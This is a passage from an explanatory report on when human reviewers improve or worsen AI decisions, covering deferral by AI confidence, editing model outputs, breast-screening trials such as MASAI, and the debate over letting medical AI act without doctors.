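All four systems were much simpler than current AI. The bail tool added up points, the hiring test scored a questionnaire, the forecasting software projected past sales, and the child-welfare tool estimated risk from fields in a database. None could process a phone call or a letter. People knew a good deal that the systems left out, which should have made useful overrides easier to find, but most of the judges still made the results worse.

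Current AI can use much more of the evidence, so a person has fewer decisive facts to add. Angelova and colleagues also replaced the points system with a somewhat stronger algorithm, a machine-learning model that used the same facts. The estimated share of judges who did worse than the algorithm rose from 90% to 95%.

Language models can also fail in ways a points system cannot, such as inventing a source. A person with access to the real source can easily catch that, much as the hotline workers caught wrong scores by checking the records. The rates from these older studies should not be applied to a current system. But inconsistency, blame and misleading details come from the people and their workplace, so they are likely to persist.

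### Editing a language model's work

When the output is a report instead of a score, a person can make it worse by rewriting it. In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2025) had more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers do professional tasks, either without AI or with one of 13 language models. The quality results come from five writing and analysis tasks, such as interpreting a test of a website's checkout page, choosing a steel supplier and planning a skincare company's response to a scandal. Experienced professionals graded the work from 0 to 7.

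| Who did the work | Average grade |
|---|---|
| People without AI | 3.5 |
| Weaker models alone | 3.3 to 3.7 |
| People with a model, weak or strong | about 4.3 |
| Strongest models alone | 5 to 6 |

People improved on the weaker models' answers but scored well below the strongest models. For each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model, the grade for its own answers rose by about half a point, but the grade for people using it did not rise. Merali concludes that participants made the best answers worse by pulling them towards their own level.

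This is an inference, because Merali collected the AI-only answers separately. The comparison does not show which sentences participants changed, or whether they ever saw an answer as good as the AI-only one. They may have asked the model for help with only part of the task, or described it badly, in which case the loss occurred before any editing. Merali also collected only 109 AI-only answers from 11 models, about ten per model, so each model's grade is uncertain.

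Participants doubled their pay if they scored 5 or more, so those with the strongest models had good reason to submit the model's answer unchanged. But they earned nothing for work graded 0 or 1, and Merali says such grades typically reflected ignored instructions or evidence of bot use, so some participants may have rewritten good text to make it look like their own.

To find out whether editing makes the work worse, an organisation would have to save each AI draft alongside the final version and have judges grade both without knowing which is which. If editors are making drafts more like the work they are used to, they will improve weak drafts and worsen strong ones, so the final grades will be similar however good the drafts were.

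The effect is not universal. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2024) reports an earlier experiment with 300 professional translators, in which a tenfold increase in computing power raised the grades of their AI-assisted work by 0.18 standard deviations. A translator can check each sentence against the original text, while a consultant judging an unfamiliar strategy has nothing similar to compare it with. This difference may explain why better models improved the translators' work but not the consultants', though neither experiment tested this.

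## Changing which cases the human sees, and when

A reviewer who makes an AI's results worse overall may still improve them on some cases. Before choosing between reviewing every case and reviewing none, an organisation can change which cases people see, whether they answer before or after the AI, and which outputs they may overrule.

### Selecting cases by the AI's confidence

Suppose an AI handles 10,000 cases and gives a confidence level for each output. A reviewer catches 60% of its errors and changes 4% of its right answers to wrong ones.

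| AI's confidence | Cases | AI errors | Caught | Introduced | Change in errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 7,000 | 70 | 42 | 277 | +235 |
| Middle | 2,000 | 100 | 60 | 76 | +16 |
| Low | 1,000 | 300 | 180 | 28 | −152 |
| All | 10,000 | 470 | 282 | 381 | +99 |

Reviewing every case raises the number of errors from 470 to 569. Reviewing only the low band reduces it to 318 and takes a tenth of the work. By the break-even formula, this reviewer helps only where the AI is wrong in more than 6.25% of cases. The AI's error rate in the middle band is 5%, slightly too low for review to help.

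The example assumes that the reviewer does equally well in every band, which is unlikely. Cases that are hard for the AI may also be hard for people, and a reviewer who knows that every case is doubtful may override more often. If the reviewer caught only 40% of the errors in the low band and changed 18% of the correct answers to wrong ones, they would catch 120 errors and introduce 126, so even this selective review would add six errors overall.

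Setting up deferral of this kind takes five steps:

1. Run the AI on past cases with known answers and record its confidence in each output.
2. Sort the cases into bands and calculate the AI's error rate in each.
3. Have people review a sample from every band, and measure their catch and introduction rates there.
4. Pass a band to people only if the harm they prevent outweighs the harm they introduce and the cost of their time.
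5. Once the system is running, keep checking a random sample of the outputs that nobody reviews.

Deferral needs confidence scores that separate right outputs from wrong ones, which good calibration does not guarantee. An AI that is wrong in 4.7% of cases and reports 95.3% confidence every time is perfectly calibrated, but its identical scores can't be used to choose which cases to review. An AI that reports 99.9%, 99% and 90% in the three bands above is badly overconfident, since it is right only 99%, 95% and 70% of the time. Its scores still rank the bands correctly, and past results show how often the AI is right at each score.

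The main weakness of deferral is that nobody sees the AI's confident errors. In the example, 170 of the 318 remaining errors are in the two bands that skip review. If a change in the incoming cases tripled the error rate in the high band, there would be 140 more errors, and no reviewer would see any of them. The fifth step matters because a random check of 700 high-confidence outputs would then find about 21 errors instead of the usual 7.

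### A test on fact-checking

*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) tested deferral with members of the American public, who judged whether statements based on Wikipedia were true. Participants could search the web and earned a bonus for each right answer. The AI, GPT-4o without web access, gave each statement a probability of being true, and the researchers had calibrated these probabilities against known answers.

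In the first stage, 1,501 people saw the AI's probability for every statement. They were right 73.5% of the time, almost the same as the 73.3% they would have scored by copying the AI. But they did worse than the AI when its probability was below 33% or above 69%, and better when it was in between. At 50%, where the AI's probability favored neither answer, they were right 62% of the time.

The researchers used these results to design several arrangements, which they tested on new participants.

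| Arrangement | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People decide everything without the AI | 68.9% |
| People decide everything and see the AI's probability | 72.3% |
| AI decides everything | 73.3% |
| AI decides confident cases, people decide the rest without its view | 74.7% |
| AI decides confident cases, people decide the rest and see its view | 74.9% |

Giving people only the uncertain statements worked better than either full review or full automation. It also cut the average time people spent per statement from about 45 seconds to 20, counting automated statements as zero. Showing people the AI's view of the uncertain statements made no significant difference, which makes sense because a probability near 50% contains little information. When people had to decide every statement, seeing the AI's view helped by about 3.5 points, and a version with only three possible probabilities worked as well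 as the exact figure.

The researchers estimated that a program using both the AI's probability and the person's own would have been right 75.3% of the time, only 0.4 points more than simple deferral. Confidence-based selection did better here than when Shi and colleagues had programs choose between answers, perhaps because the cut-offs here came from data on the same task.

#### The key assumption

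Agarwal and colleagues predict how untested arrangements would perform by assuming that people's accuracy depends only on the probability they see. Under this assumption, someone who sees "70%" does equally well whether the AI gave that statement 70% or the figure is an average over statements at 50% and 90%, and the wording makes no difference.

The predictions for all five arrangements involving people were within 1.6 points of the results. The largest error in predicted accuracy was for people working without the AI, who did better than predicted, probably because the statements that were easy for the AI were also somewhat easier for them. The assumption is riskier when both sides rely on the same evidence, as when a blurred scan is equally hard for the AI and the radiologist to read. In this experiment, the correlation between the AI's judgements and those of unaided people was only 0.13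 to 0.20. A hospital that uses this method to choose an arrangement should therefore still test that arrangement.

Marginal Revolution's *Against human-AI collaboration* (2023) quotes an earlier paper on radiologists, by Agarwal, Moehring and two other co-authors, with a similar conclusion: unless radiologists can correct their mistakes in using AI, most cases should go to a human alone or the AI alone, rather than to a human with AI help. But the reasons differed, as the radiologists gave the AI's information too little weight, while the fact-checkers mostly gave their own too much. Correcting the fact-checkers' overconfidence would have raised their accuracy by 1.7 points, and correcting their neglect of the AI by only 0.1.

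#### With a better AI

The researchers also calculated what would happen if GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model of mid-2026, replaced GPT-4o. With web access, Sol was right on 86.4% of the statements. The best policy would send 13.9% of statements to people, down from 45.5%, and its gain over full automation would shrink from 2.3 points to 0.4. If people decided every statement with Sol's help, they would be right on about 83%, over 3 points below Sol alone.

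These figures are predictions, based on how people responded to GPT-4o's probabilities in 2024. The answer key is also too unreliable to show whether a difference of 0.4 points is real. The researchers examined 20 of Sol's apparent errors and found that 12 came from wrong or ambiguous reference answers.

### How many outputs experts must check first

An organisation needs evidence that its AI's confident outputs are good enough before it stops reviewing them. Cho and Sun (2026), in *Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows*, worked out how much evidence it needs. In their system, one AI answers a question and a second AI scores the answer and suggests corrections, for up to ten rounds. The system releases the first answer that scores above a threshold, and a person handles the question if none does. Before launch, experts judge a sample of the answers that would have been released.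 The organisation uses a threshold only if a statistical test shows, with 90% confidence, that the error rate among released answers is within its limit.

The number of expert judgements required depends mainly on the margin between that limit and the true error rate, growing with the margin's inverse square. If the limit is 5%, an AI whose released answers are wrong 3% of the time needs roughly four times as many judgements as one that is wrong 1% of the time. In a simulation, shrinking the margin from 5 percentage points to 1 raised the requirement from 600 judgements to 16,300. Cho and Sun prove that no other method avoids this inverse-square growth. Running the AI more often doesn't help, because its scores cannot establish whether experts would accept its answers.

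They tested the method on 8,495 questions about financial reports, with a 5% limit. The table includes two simpler rules that used the second AI's scores but no expert judgements.

| Rule for releasing answers | Share released | Errors among released answers |
|---|---|---|
| Three scores in a row of at least 0.90 | 86.9% | 8.2% |
| Five scores in a row of at least 0.95 | 76.9% | 5.7% |
| Tested threshold, 1,000 expert judgements | 2.5% | 1.2% |
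| Tested threshold, 5,000 expert judgements | 24.2% | 1.2% |

Even five high scores in a row were not enough to meet the limit, because confident errors still got through. The tested thresholds met it, but with 1,000 judgements the method had enough evidence to approve a threshold in only 3 of 30 trial runs. In the other 27, it sent every question to a person. With 5,000 judgements, it approved a threshold in nearly every run. On a harder set of questions, 800 judgements were never enough to approve a threshold at the 5% limit.

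The test simulated experts by taking their judgements from a corrected answer key. Real experts would disagree on some answers, making a small margin even harder to establish. The guarantee covers only released answers, so people could still do badly on the questions they receive. It also holds only while the AI and the mix of questions stay the same, so a new model version would need new judgements.

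### When workers choose what to check

In many workplaces, nobody sets a threshold, and workers decide for themselves what to hand to the AI and how carefully to check it. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who weighs the chance of a wrong result against the effort of the job. The worker's best choice is to do the task, hand it over unchecked, or hand it over and check the result. A small change in the worker's skill or the AI's accuracy can cause a sudden switch from one option to another.

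Suppose a worker gets a task right 75% of the time, spending 2 units of effort, and is too poor at spotting AI errors for checking to be worthwhile. As in the paper's illustration, a right result is worth 14 units more than a wrong one to the worker and 26 units more to the employer. If the AI is right 60% of the time, handing the task over would lose the worker 15% × 14 = 2.1 units through extra errors. That is more than the 2 units of effort saved, so the worker does the task. If the AI improves to 65%, the loss falls to 1.4 units and the worker hands the task over. The AI's improvement therefore lowers the share of right results from 75% to 65%.

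The worker in this example loses less from errors than the employer does, and is not lazy or biased. Workers who are good at checking can use the same AI to produce better results than before, so Huang and colleagues expect AI to widen the gap between strong and weak checkers. In the model, rewarding visible checking makes more workers check, but the size of the effect depends on their ability. The model leaves out errors introduced by workers, because they redo only outputs that are wrong.

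The paper uses real data only as an illustration. Working alone, one clinician reading chest X-rays matched the experts on every finding in 17 of 38 cases. With the AI, the clinician matched them in 15 and took about a third less time. The AI by itself matched them in 14. A difference of two cases could easily be chance, but a worker might accept some loss of accuracy to save time where a hospital might not.

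People can also choose badly which cases to hand to an AI because they cannot tell some cases apart. *Designing Algorithmic Delegates* (Greenwood, Levy and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an AI that books flights. If its users never trust it with business trips, its designer should improve it on personal trips, even if it gets worse at business trips. The paper also proves that the AI that is most accurate on its own can be a far worse choice than one designed for the cases people hand over.

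People can also write the selection rules in advance. In *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation*, Lai, Carton and colleagues (2022) had 240 online workers choose keywords to mark comments on which an AI's "toxic" label could be trusted. The AI's labels were right more often on those comments than overall. When the AI had learned from the same online community the comments came from, the keywords and AI together beat both the AI alone and simple keyword rules. When it had learned from a different community, the combination beat the AI alone but not the keyword rules.

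### Whose answer comes first

Whether a person sees the AI's opinion before or after giving their own may affect the result. Everett, Bunning and colleagues compared the two orders on written cases in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, the trial of 70 US clinicians mentioned earlier. Clinicians scored 85% when they saw the AI's opinion first, 82% when they saw it after giving their own, and 75% with their usual resources alone. The AI alone averaged 87%.

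The 3-point difference between the orders could be due to chance, because the trial was only large enough to detect a difference of about 10 points. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts that matter most for the patient, clinicians who saw the AI's opinion first scored 8.9 points higher, a statistically significant difference. When clinicians answered first, seeing the AI's opinion afterward raised their score on those parts in 52 cases and lowered it in 12.

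When the clinician answered first, this also affected the AI, because the system gave it the clinician's answer along with the case. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list contained all three of the clinician's first diagnoses in 48% of the cases where the clinician went first, compared with 3% where the AI did, so its second opinion partly repeated the clinician's. A hospital that wants two separate opinions should have the AI answer before seeing the clinician's.

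There is only weak evidence that asking people to commit to an answer before seeing the AI's reduces automation bias, though it is a popular remedy. It did not protect physicians in the heart-sound study, and in the knee and ECG studies, people who saw the AI's answer first did better. When the AI is more accurate than its users, showing its answer first seems the better default. A team can test whether this holds for them by assigning the order at random for a few weeks.

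### Two separate readings and a third to settle disagreements

Breast screening programmes often keep the two readers' opinions separate. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes the usual procedure in Germany, in which two radiologists interpret each mammogram independently and a conference or arbiter may settle the result. An AI could replace one of the readers. Since neither reader knows the other's answer, neither can copy it, and every error that only one of them makes shows up as a disagreement.

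Suppose two readers are each wrong in 10% of yes-or-no cases and their errors are unrelated. They disagree in 18% of cases and are both wrong in 1%. If a third reader settles 80% of the disagreements correctly, the final error rate is 4.6%. If the first two are instead both wrong in 6% of cases, the final error rate is 7.6%, because the third reader never sees the errors they share.

The break-even rule still applies when a third reader settles disagreements between the AI and the human. If the AI is wrong in 1% of cases and the human in 10%, the AI is right in about 92% of their disagreements. A third reader who settles fewer than 92% of them correctly makes the results worse than the AI's alone.

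### A veto in one direction

An organisation can let a reviewer change the AI's output in only one direction. Suppose an AI reads 10,000 scans, 60 of which show cancer. It flags 50 of the scans with cancer and 200 healthy ones, and a reviewer can add or cancel flags.

| Power | Errors caught | Errors introduced |
|---|---|---|
| Adding flags | 4 missed cancers | 97 false alarms |
| Cancelling flags | 120 false alarms | 5 missed cancers |

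If missing a cancer is 50 times as harmful as a false alarm, adding flags prevents 200 units of harm and causes 97, while cancelling them prevents 120 and causes 250. A reviewer who can do both does more harm than good, but one who can only add flags is useful. If missing a cancer is only 10 times as harmful, it is better to let the reviewer only cancel flags. Whether a reviewer should add or cancel flags therefore depends on the reviewer's record and the harm of each error.

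In two of the field studies described earlier, people's judgement was much more useful in one direction than in the other, which shows why this could work. Demand planners would have improved their forecasts far more if they had made only downward changes. Child-abuse hotline workers often noticed when a risk score was too low, but were worse at noticing when it was too high.

The AI's power can also be limited. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes an earlier study, ScreenTrustCAD, in which two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result. A case with a high enough AI risk score went to a conference of radiologists even if neither reader had flagged it. The AI could add cases to the conference but not remove them. The trial in *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening* used an AI in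 a similar way after radiologists had found nothing. Women with risk scores in the top 6.9% could join the trial, which randomly assigned them to receive an extra MRI scan or not. A wrong score could lead to an unnecessary scan but not cancel a radiologist's finding.

### Explanations and alternative answers

Changing which cases people see is more dependable than changing what they see along with the AI's answer. Explanations did not reliably help clinicians spot a biased model's errors, and persuasive explanations made laypeople trust the AI whether it was right or wrong. Explanations may be more useful for choosing cases in advance, since they helped people find good keywords more efficiently in the experiment by Lai and colleagues.

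An AI can also offer several possible answers, so that the person has to choose one instead of approving a single suggestion. This helps only if people recognise the right answer, and the raters in Shi and colleagues' study often did not. Seeing several answers can also distract someone who already had the right one in mind.

*Multi-Round Human–AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements* (Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues, 2026) presents a method to limit that risk. The person lists the answers they consider possible, and the AI responds with its own list. They can then discuss the problem and revise their lists over several rounds. The user sets separate limits in advance on how often the AI's list may leave out a right answer that the person had included and how often it may leave out one that the person had missed.

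The AI scores each possible answer on how poorly it fits the case and lists those that score below a cut-off. It uses one cut-off for answers the person has proposed and another for the rest. After each problem, the method compares the lists with the right answer and adjusts the cut-offs. If the AI has been dropping too many of the person's right answers, the method raises the cut-off for their suggestions so that the AI keeps more of them. The user can also decide what counts as having had the right answer, such as listing it once or keeping it for two rounds in a row.

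The method kept both kinds of failure at the chosen rates in simulated medical diagnosis, where a language model played the human, and in a picture puzzle with real people. Tightening or loosening the limits changed people's accuracy predictably. But the method controls only the AI's list, so a person can still abandon a right answer that is on it. An AI can also meet strict limits by making its list too long to be useful.

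The limit is a percentage of all problems, including those where the person never had the right answer. If people start with the right answer in half of the problems, a 5% limit allows the AI to drop it in 10% of those. The method also must be given the right answer after every problem, so it can't be used for many jobs.

### Breast screening in Sweden

The best evidence from a large deployment comes from MASAI, a randomised trial in the Swedish breast screening programme. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026), published in The Lancet, reports its latest results. The trial assigned 53,043 women to AI-supported screening and 52,872 to standard reading by two radiologists between April 2021 and December 2022, according to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*.

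In MASAI, the AI gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10, which determined how many radiologists read it. One radiologist read those with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The AI also marked suspicious areas on the images.

The main outcome was the rate of *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose between a clear screening result and the next screening. The table combines figures from HealthDay (2026), Diagnostic Imaging (2026) and the position paper *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*.

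| Result | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists' reading work fell by 44% with AI-supported screening. The trial met its aim of showing that this screening did not lead to meaningfully more interval cancers. The interval cancer rate was 12% lower with AI (about 82 cancers compared with 93), but the difference was not statistically significant.

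Screening with AI found about 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but interval cancers fell by only 0.2 per 1,000, so most of the extra cancers would probably not have caused symptoms before the next screening. Finding them early may still save lives. According to the position paper, most were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. But some might never have caused harm, and only longer follow-up can show how many.

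Selecting cases by risk score could still miss cancers. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* tested the version of the AI used in MASAI and a newer one on past Norwegian mammograms. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers radiologists had found at screening, compared with 87.1% for the MASAI version, but both gave it to only about 45% of the interval cancers. Under MASAI's rule, more than half of the women who later developed an interval cancer would have had one reader instead of two.

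A second reader could not have found all of those cancers. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025) report that radiologists who re-examined the earlier mammograms of 119 Swiss women with interval cancers saw signs of cancer in only 31% of cases.

MASAI changed both the number of readers and what they saw, so its results don't separate the effect of the risk scores from that of the marks on the images. The trial is good evidence that this arrangement can replace two radiologists working without AI. But because it had no group in which the AI read mammograms alone, it doesn't show whether the radiologists improved on the AI's own readings.

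## Deciding whether to remove the human

MASAI reduced the number of radiologists reading most mammograms from two to one. Removing the last one is a bigger step, because the AI's output would then take effect without anyone seeing it first. Emanuel, Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla want medicine to prepare for that step. In *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, they make four claims:

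1. AI alone matches or beats doctors at gathering information from patients, diagnosing, choosing tests, prescribing by the guidelines and managing chronic disease, and its lead will grow.
2. Where AI alone is consistently better than people alone, it is also better than the two together.
3. As AI improves, a doctor who overrules it is more and more likely to be wrong.
4. Keeping doctors in the loop will therefore make care worse.

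The argument covers only cognitive work, since surgery, childbirth and other physical procedures still need people. The paper predicts that autonomous AI will be ready for some medical workflows, perhaps many, by 2030.

Three of the four have a financial interest in the outcome. Vinod Khosla has invested in OpenAI and in Curai Health, whose chief executive is his son Neal, according to Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026). The Medical Republic's *JAMA editors hallucinating, not AI*, a hostile opinion piece, adds that Emanuel is a venture partner at Oak HC/FT, an investment firm with healthcare investments of its own. The oncologist Vinay Prasad answers that most essays in JAMA come from people who profit from what they recommend. The American Medical Association (AMA) also has an interest, because it represents the doctors whose work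 is at stake. These interests are a good reason to scrutinize which studies each side cites, but they don't show who is right.

### Whether AI alone beats doctors

Most of the evidence comes from prepared cases. OpenAI's o3 model put the right diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, compared with 15.9% for 20 doctors who read 302 of them. Both doctor and case counts match the trial by McDuff and colleagues, in which doctors did noticeably better with a search engine than unaided. A Microsoft system found the right diagnosis about four times as often as doctors on 56 difficult cases, but the doctors had to work without colleagues, textbooks or the internet. The gap would probably be smaller if doctors had their usual resources.

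Google's AMIE used text chat to interview actors playing patients. Expert physicians rated it favourably for drawing out the patient's complaint in 97% of cases, compared with 50% for doctors who did the same interviews. For family history, the figures were 50% and 21%. Doctors rarely interview patients by typing, which may have put them at a disadvantage.

One of the cited trials did involve real treatment. People with type 2 diabetes who adjusted their insulin with a voice-based AI reached the best dose in a median of 15 days, while those under standard care took more than 56 days. However, adjusting the dose of one drug is a much narrower task than diagnosing a patient.

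In *Ezekiel Emanuel* (Southwick, 2026), the cardiologist Eric Topol objects that the claim "remains unproven" because the studies did not come from real-world medicine. Emanuel largely concedes this and blames the lack of real-world trials on missing rules for regulation, liability and payment. But a hospital can learn a good deal without those rules by running the AI silently alongside its doctors and having judges compare their answers. That would measure the AI's accuracy, but not what happens to patients when it acts.

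A commenter on Prasad's post objects more specifically that in nearly all these studies, an expert had already assembled the case and checked its facts. Real records contain mistakes that clinicians copy from one note to the next, and the doctor may be the only one trying to find out what is true.

Emanuel and Baker-Butler partly answer Wachter's criticism in a reply he published in *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited* (2026). They point to the 461 urgent-care visits at the Cedars-Sinai clinic, where the AI collected the facts from patients itself and judges still preferred its recommendations. This is good evidence that an AI does not always need a doctor to prepare the case, although Shahriar notes that these were the simplest complaints in the simplest setting.

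The Boston emergency cases suggest another limit, because o1's lead was clearest when patients arrived and shrank as more information came in. allenlimd argues that no emergency department decision depends only on the diagnoses listed at arrival.

The claim is therefore strongest for narrow tasks in which the AI can get the facts itself. Most of the studies used models much less capable than current ones, so they probably understate what AI can now do with a well-prepared case. They provide much less evidence about how AI would handle a confused patient with an unreliable record.

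### Whether a doctor makes a better AI worse

The main support for the second claim is the 2024 review by Vaccaro and colleagues, in which human-AI teams did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better than people. The JAMA article also cites a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies, which found that doctors with AI did not outperform the AI alone. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the doctors with AI may have done just as well as the AI alone.

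The paper's example from outside medicine is chess. A computer beat the world champion in 1997, and by 2017 computers alone had overtaken the best teams of people and computers. But both partners in a chess team see the whole board, whereas a doctor may know a decisive fact that is missing from the patient's record.

The reviews average results over the arrangements researchers happened to test. In most of those, a person saw the AI's answer to every case and then decided. Other arrangements have outperformed an AI that was more accurate than its users. This happened in the fact-checking study when people decided only the uncertain cases, and in the knee and ECG studies when they saw the AI's answer first.

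In the two medical studies, the people who worked alone and those who saw the AI's answer first were in different groups, so the gains are less certain than they look. Even so, the results show that the claim does not always hold. If doctors worsen the results of an AI that outperforms them, a hospital can remove them or change what they do. It should compare the AI alone with the best arrangement of doctors and AI it can find, which may not be its current one.

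The room for such gains may shrink as AI improves, as the fact-checking researchers predicted for their own task.

### Whether overrides get worse as AI improves

Emanuel told Southwick that if an AI is right 99.9% of the time, doctors who correct it can also introduce errors, and that the better the AI is, the more likely this becomes. For yes-or-no decisions, the share of overrides that are right is

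c × e ÷ (c × e + i × (1 − e))

The table shows what happens to this share as the AI improves.

| AI error rate (e) | Catch rate (c) | Introduction rate (i) | Share of overrides that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | 2% | 74% |
| 1% | 50% | 2% | 20% |
| 0.1% | 50% | 2% | 2% |
| 1% | 50% | 0.2% | 72% |
| 0.1% | 50% | 0.02% | 71% |

If doctors keep changing 2% of right answers to wrong ones, Emanuel is correct, and nearly all their overrides of the best AI are mistakes. In the last two rows, the rate of these introduced errors falls as fast as the AI error rate, so the overrides stay about as accurate as before. But from the first row to the last, doctors must become a hundred times less likely to change a right answer while still catching half of the AI's errors.

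That is hard for somebody who overrides on a general impression, and easier for somebody who overrides only on a fact they can check, such as an allergy the AI did not know about. But a hospital that knows which facts justify an override can often give those facts to the AI.

No study described here followed the same reviewers through several versions of an AI and measured their rates of errors caught and errors introduced each time. The indirect evidence supports Emanuel's view. In Merali's experiment, stronger language models did not improve the work of the people using them, and a stronger algorithm outperformed more of the bail judges than the original tool had. An organisation without its own measurements should expect its reviewers' overrides to get worse as its AI gets better.

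### From better answers to better care

Even if the first three claims hold for a task, patients are worse off only if the lost accuracy affects their health. Sumant Ranji, a physician at the University of California, San Francisco, doubts that it always does. In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD, on "Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians"*, he points to decades of quality-improvement efforts in which hospitals did better on measurable steps of care but patients did not necessarily do better. In the Kenyan trial of AI Consult, for example, the tool improved clinicians' notes and treatment plans but did not reduce treatment failures.

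This warning is fair, but it also applies to the argument for keeping the human. The Kenyan trial tested clinicians who used an AI, so it isn't evidence that keeping the clinician leads to better outcomes. For most of the tasks in dispute, nobody has shown that it does.

The AMA's objection is broader. Its chief executive, John Whyte, replied that Emanuel may be right about the tasks, but that medicine is more than a collection of them. He also asked Axios whether anyone with chest pain would want an AI to treat them in an emergency room. Chest pain is a weak example against the JAMA article because it needs examination and often physical treatment. A repeat prescription for blood-pressure tablets would have been harder for the AMA to argue.

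Robert Wachter, who chairs the department of medicine at UCSF, takes a position between the two. He agrees that AI will often beat doctors when given a well-prepared set of facts, and that doctors may sometimes get in the way. He disagrees about the rest of a doctor's job, which he compares to a doorman's, as TecnoAndroid's *IA autonoma in medicina* explains. People expected automatic doors to put doormen out of work, but luxury buildings still employ them because they also accept parcels, feed pets and listen to complaints. Doctors likewise break bad news and help patients choose.

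Emanuel and Baker-Butler answer that keeping a doorman doesn't kill anyone. They cite estimates that American doctors misdiagnose about 12 million cases a year, and that 15% to 35% of older people living at home receive drugs considered inappropriate for their age. These figures describe doctors working without current AI, so they support using AI but do not show that a doctor who checks an AI does harm.

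The doorman comparison supports keeping a person with the patient, but not letting that person overrule the AI's diagnosis. A doctor could explain a prognosis and help the patient make a decision without changing the AI's reading of the scan. Prasad also questions how much of the comforting has to come from a specialist, since a nurse with a good bedside manner might do it better.

Khosla has since asked for something more modest than the JAMA article might suggest. In *Medicine Needs to Get Serious About AI*, he calls for a willingness to experiment with medical care in which the AI is in control. He also discloses that he has invested in a start-up where doctors supervise AI assistants.

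### Reasons to keep a person who does not raise accuracy

An AI can have good average results and still make rare, severe errors. If it has made no severe error in n cases, its true rate of severe errors could still be as high as about 3/n, with 95% confidence. Ruling out a rate above one in 10,000 at that confidence therefore takes about 30,000 cases without a severe error. In the RAND Corporation's *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock used the same reasoning to calculate that a fleet of self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that it was no deadlier than human drivers.

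When an AI's rare mistakes could be disastrous, a reviewer helps only if they would recognise one. If an AI makes a potentially fatal mistake once in 20,000 outputs, someone who reviews 50 outputs a day, 220 days a year, will see one about every two years, after approving thousands of harmless outputs. It is safer to list the dangerous actions in advance, such as prescribing a dose above the usual maximum, and have the software hold those for a person to review.

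An AI may also stop working well when conditions change, such as when a hospital starts treating a different group of patients or a laboratory changes its units. People are supposed to notice this, but few participants in the heart-sound study mentioned it unprompted. Someone who compares this month's error rate with last month's is more likely to notice than someone who reads one case at a time.

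An outage or a cyberattack can take the AI away. Emanuel concedes that hospitals will need skilled doctors who can work without it. A power cut in San Francisco showed the problem on a small scale in December 2025, when traffic lights went dark and driverless Waymo taxis stopped in the streets. Waymo explained that its cars can treat a dark light as a four-way stop but sometimes ask remote staff to confirm, and the requests arrived faster than staff could answer them. The company had people in reserve, but too few to respond when every car had the same problem at once.

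Responsibility also matters, because patients want somebody to answer for a mistake, and a doctor's signature identifies who that is. In Health Populi's *Dr. Wachter Bets on A Giant Leap for AI in Health Care* (2026), Wachter relays a question from Michelle Mello, a Stanford expert on health law. If an AI is right 20 times in a row, the doctor learns to trust it, and it then goes badly wrong, is it fair for the doctor to be the one sued? The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a *moral crumple zone*, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

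Liability can also discourage the overrides that review is supposed to produce. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports research suggesting that doctors who disagree with an AI are more likely to lose a malpractice suit. A doctor who knows this has a reason to agree with the AI even when they think it is wrong. If a reviewer is kept only so that someone is responsible, it would be more honest to make the developer or the hospital liable.

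People who lose a benefit, a job or their liberty usually want to put their case to somebody who can change the decision. The EU's data protection law restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects. Where a contract or the person's consent permits such a decision, the person can ask for human intervention and contest the result. An appeal can also improve accuracy, because the person may bring facts the system didn't have. Offering appeals doesn't require anyone to check uncontested decisions.

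Each of these is a good reason to keep a person for a particular job, such as auditing, standing by for outages or hearing appeals, but not to have someone approve every output.

### When oversight is only nominal

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examined 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms. Green argues that people generally cannot provide the oversight these policies expect, as the evidence on automation bias and bad overrides suggests. He also argues that the policies can make matters worse, because an agency can defend a faulty or unjust system by pointing to the person overseeing it. When something goes wrong, that person takes the blame instead of the people who bought and designed the system.

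ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the American health insurer Cigna had, over two months, rejected more than 300,000 payment requests that a computer program had flagged, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the reporting. Nobody can open a patient's file in 1.2 seconds, so a doctor working at that speed could hardly catch an error.

Green would shift the burden of proof to agencies. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify it and produce evidence that the planned oversight works, and the public could then review and reject the plan. In their JAMA article, Emanuel and colleagues would consider letting a system run alone if people cannot correct it and it is accurate enough, whereas Green would first ask whether the agency should use it at all.

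Whether to remove the human reviewer depends on how good the system is alone. An AI that reads eye scans better than most doctors may be safe to run without one. If a risk score is often wrong about who will commit a crime, removing an ineffective reviewer ends the false reassurance of human oversight but doesn't fix the score's errors.

### What the law requires

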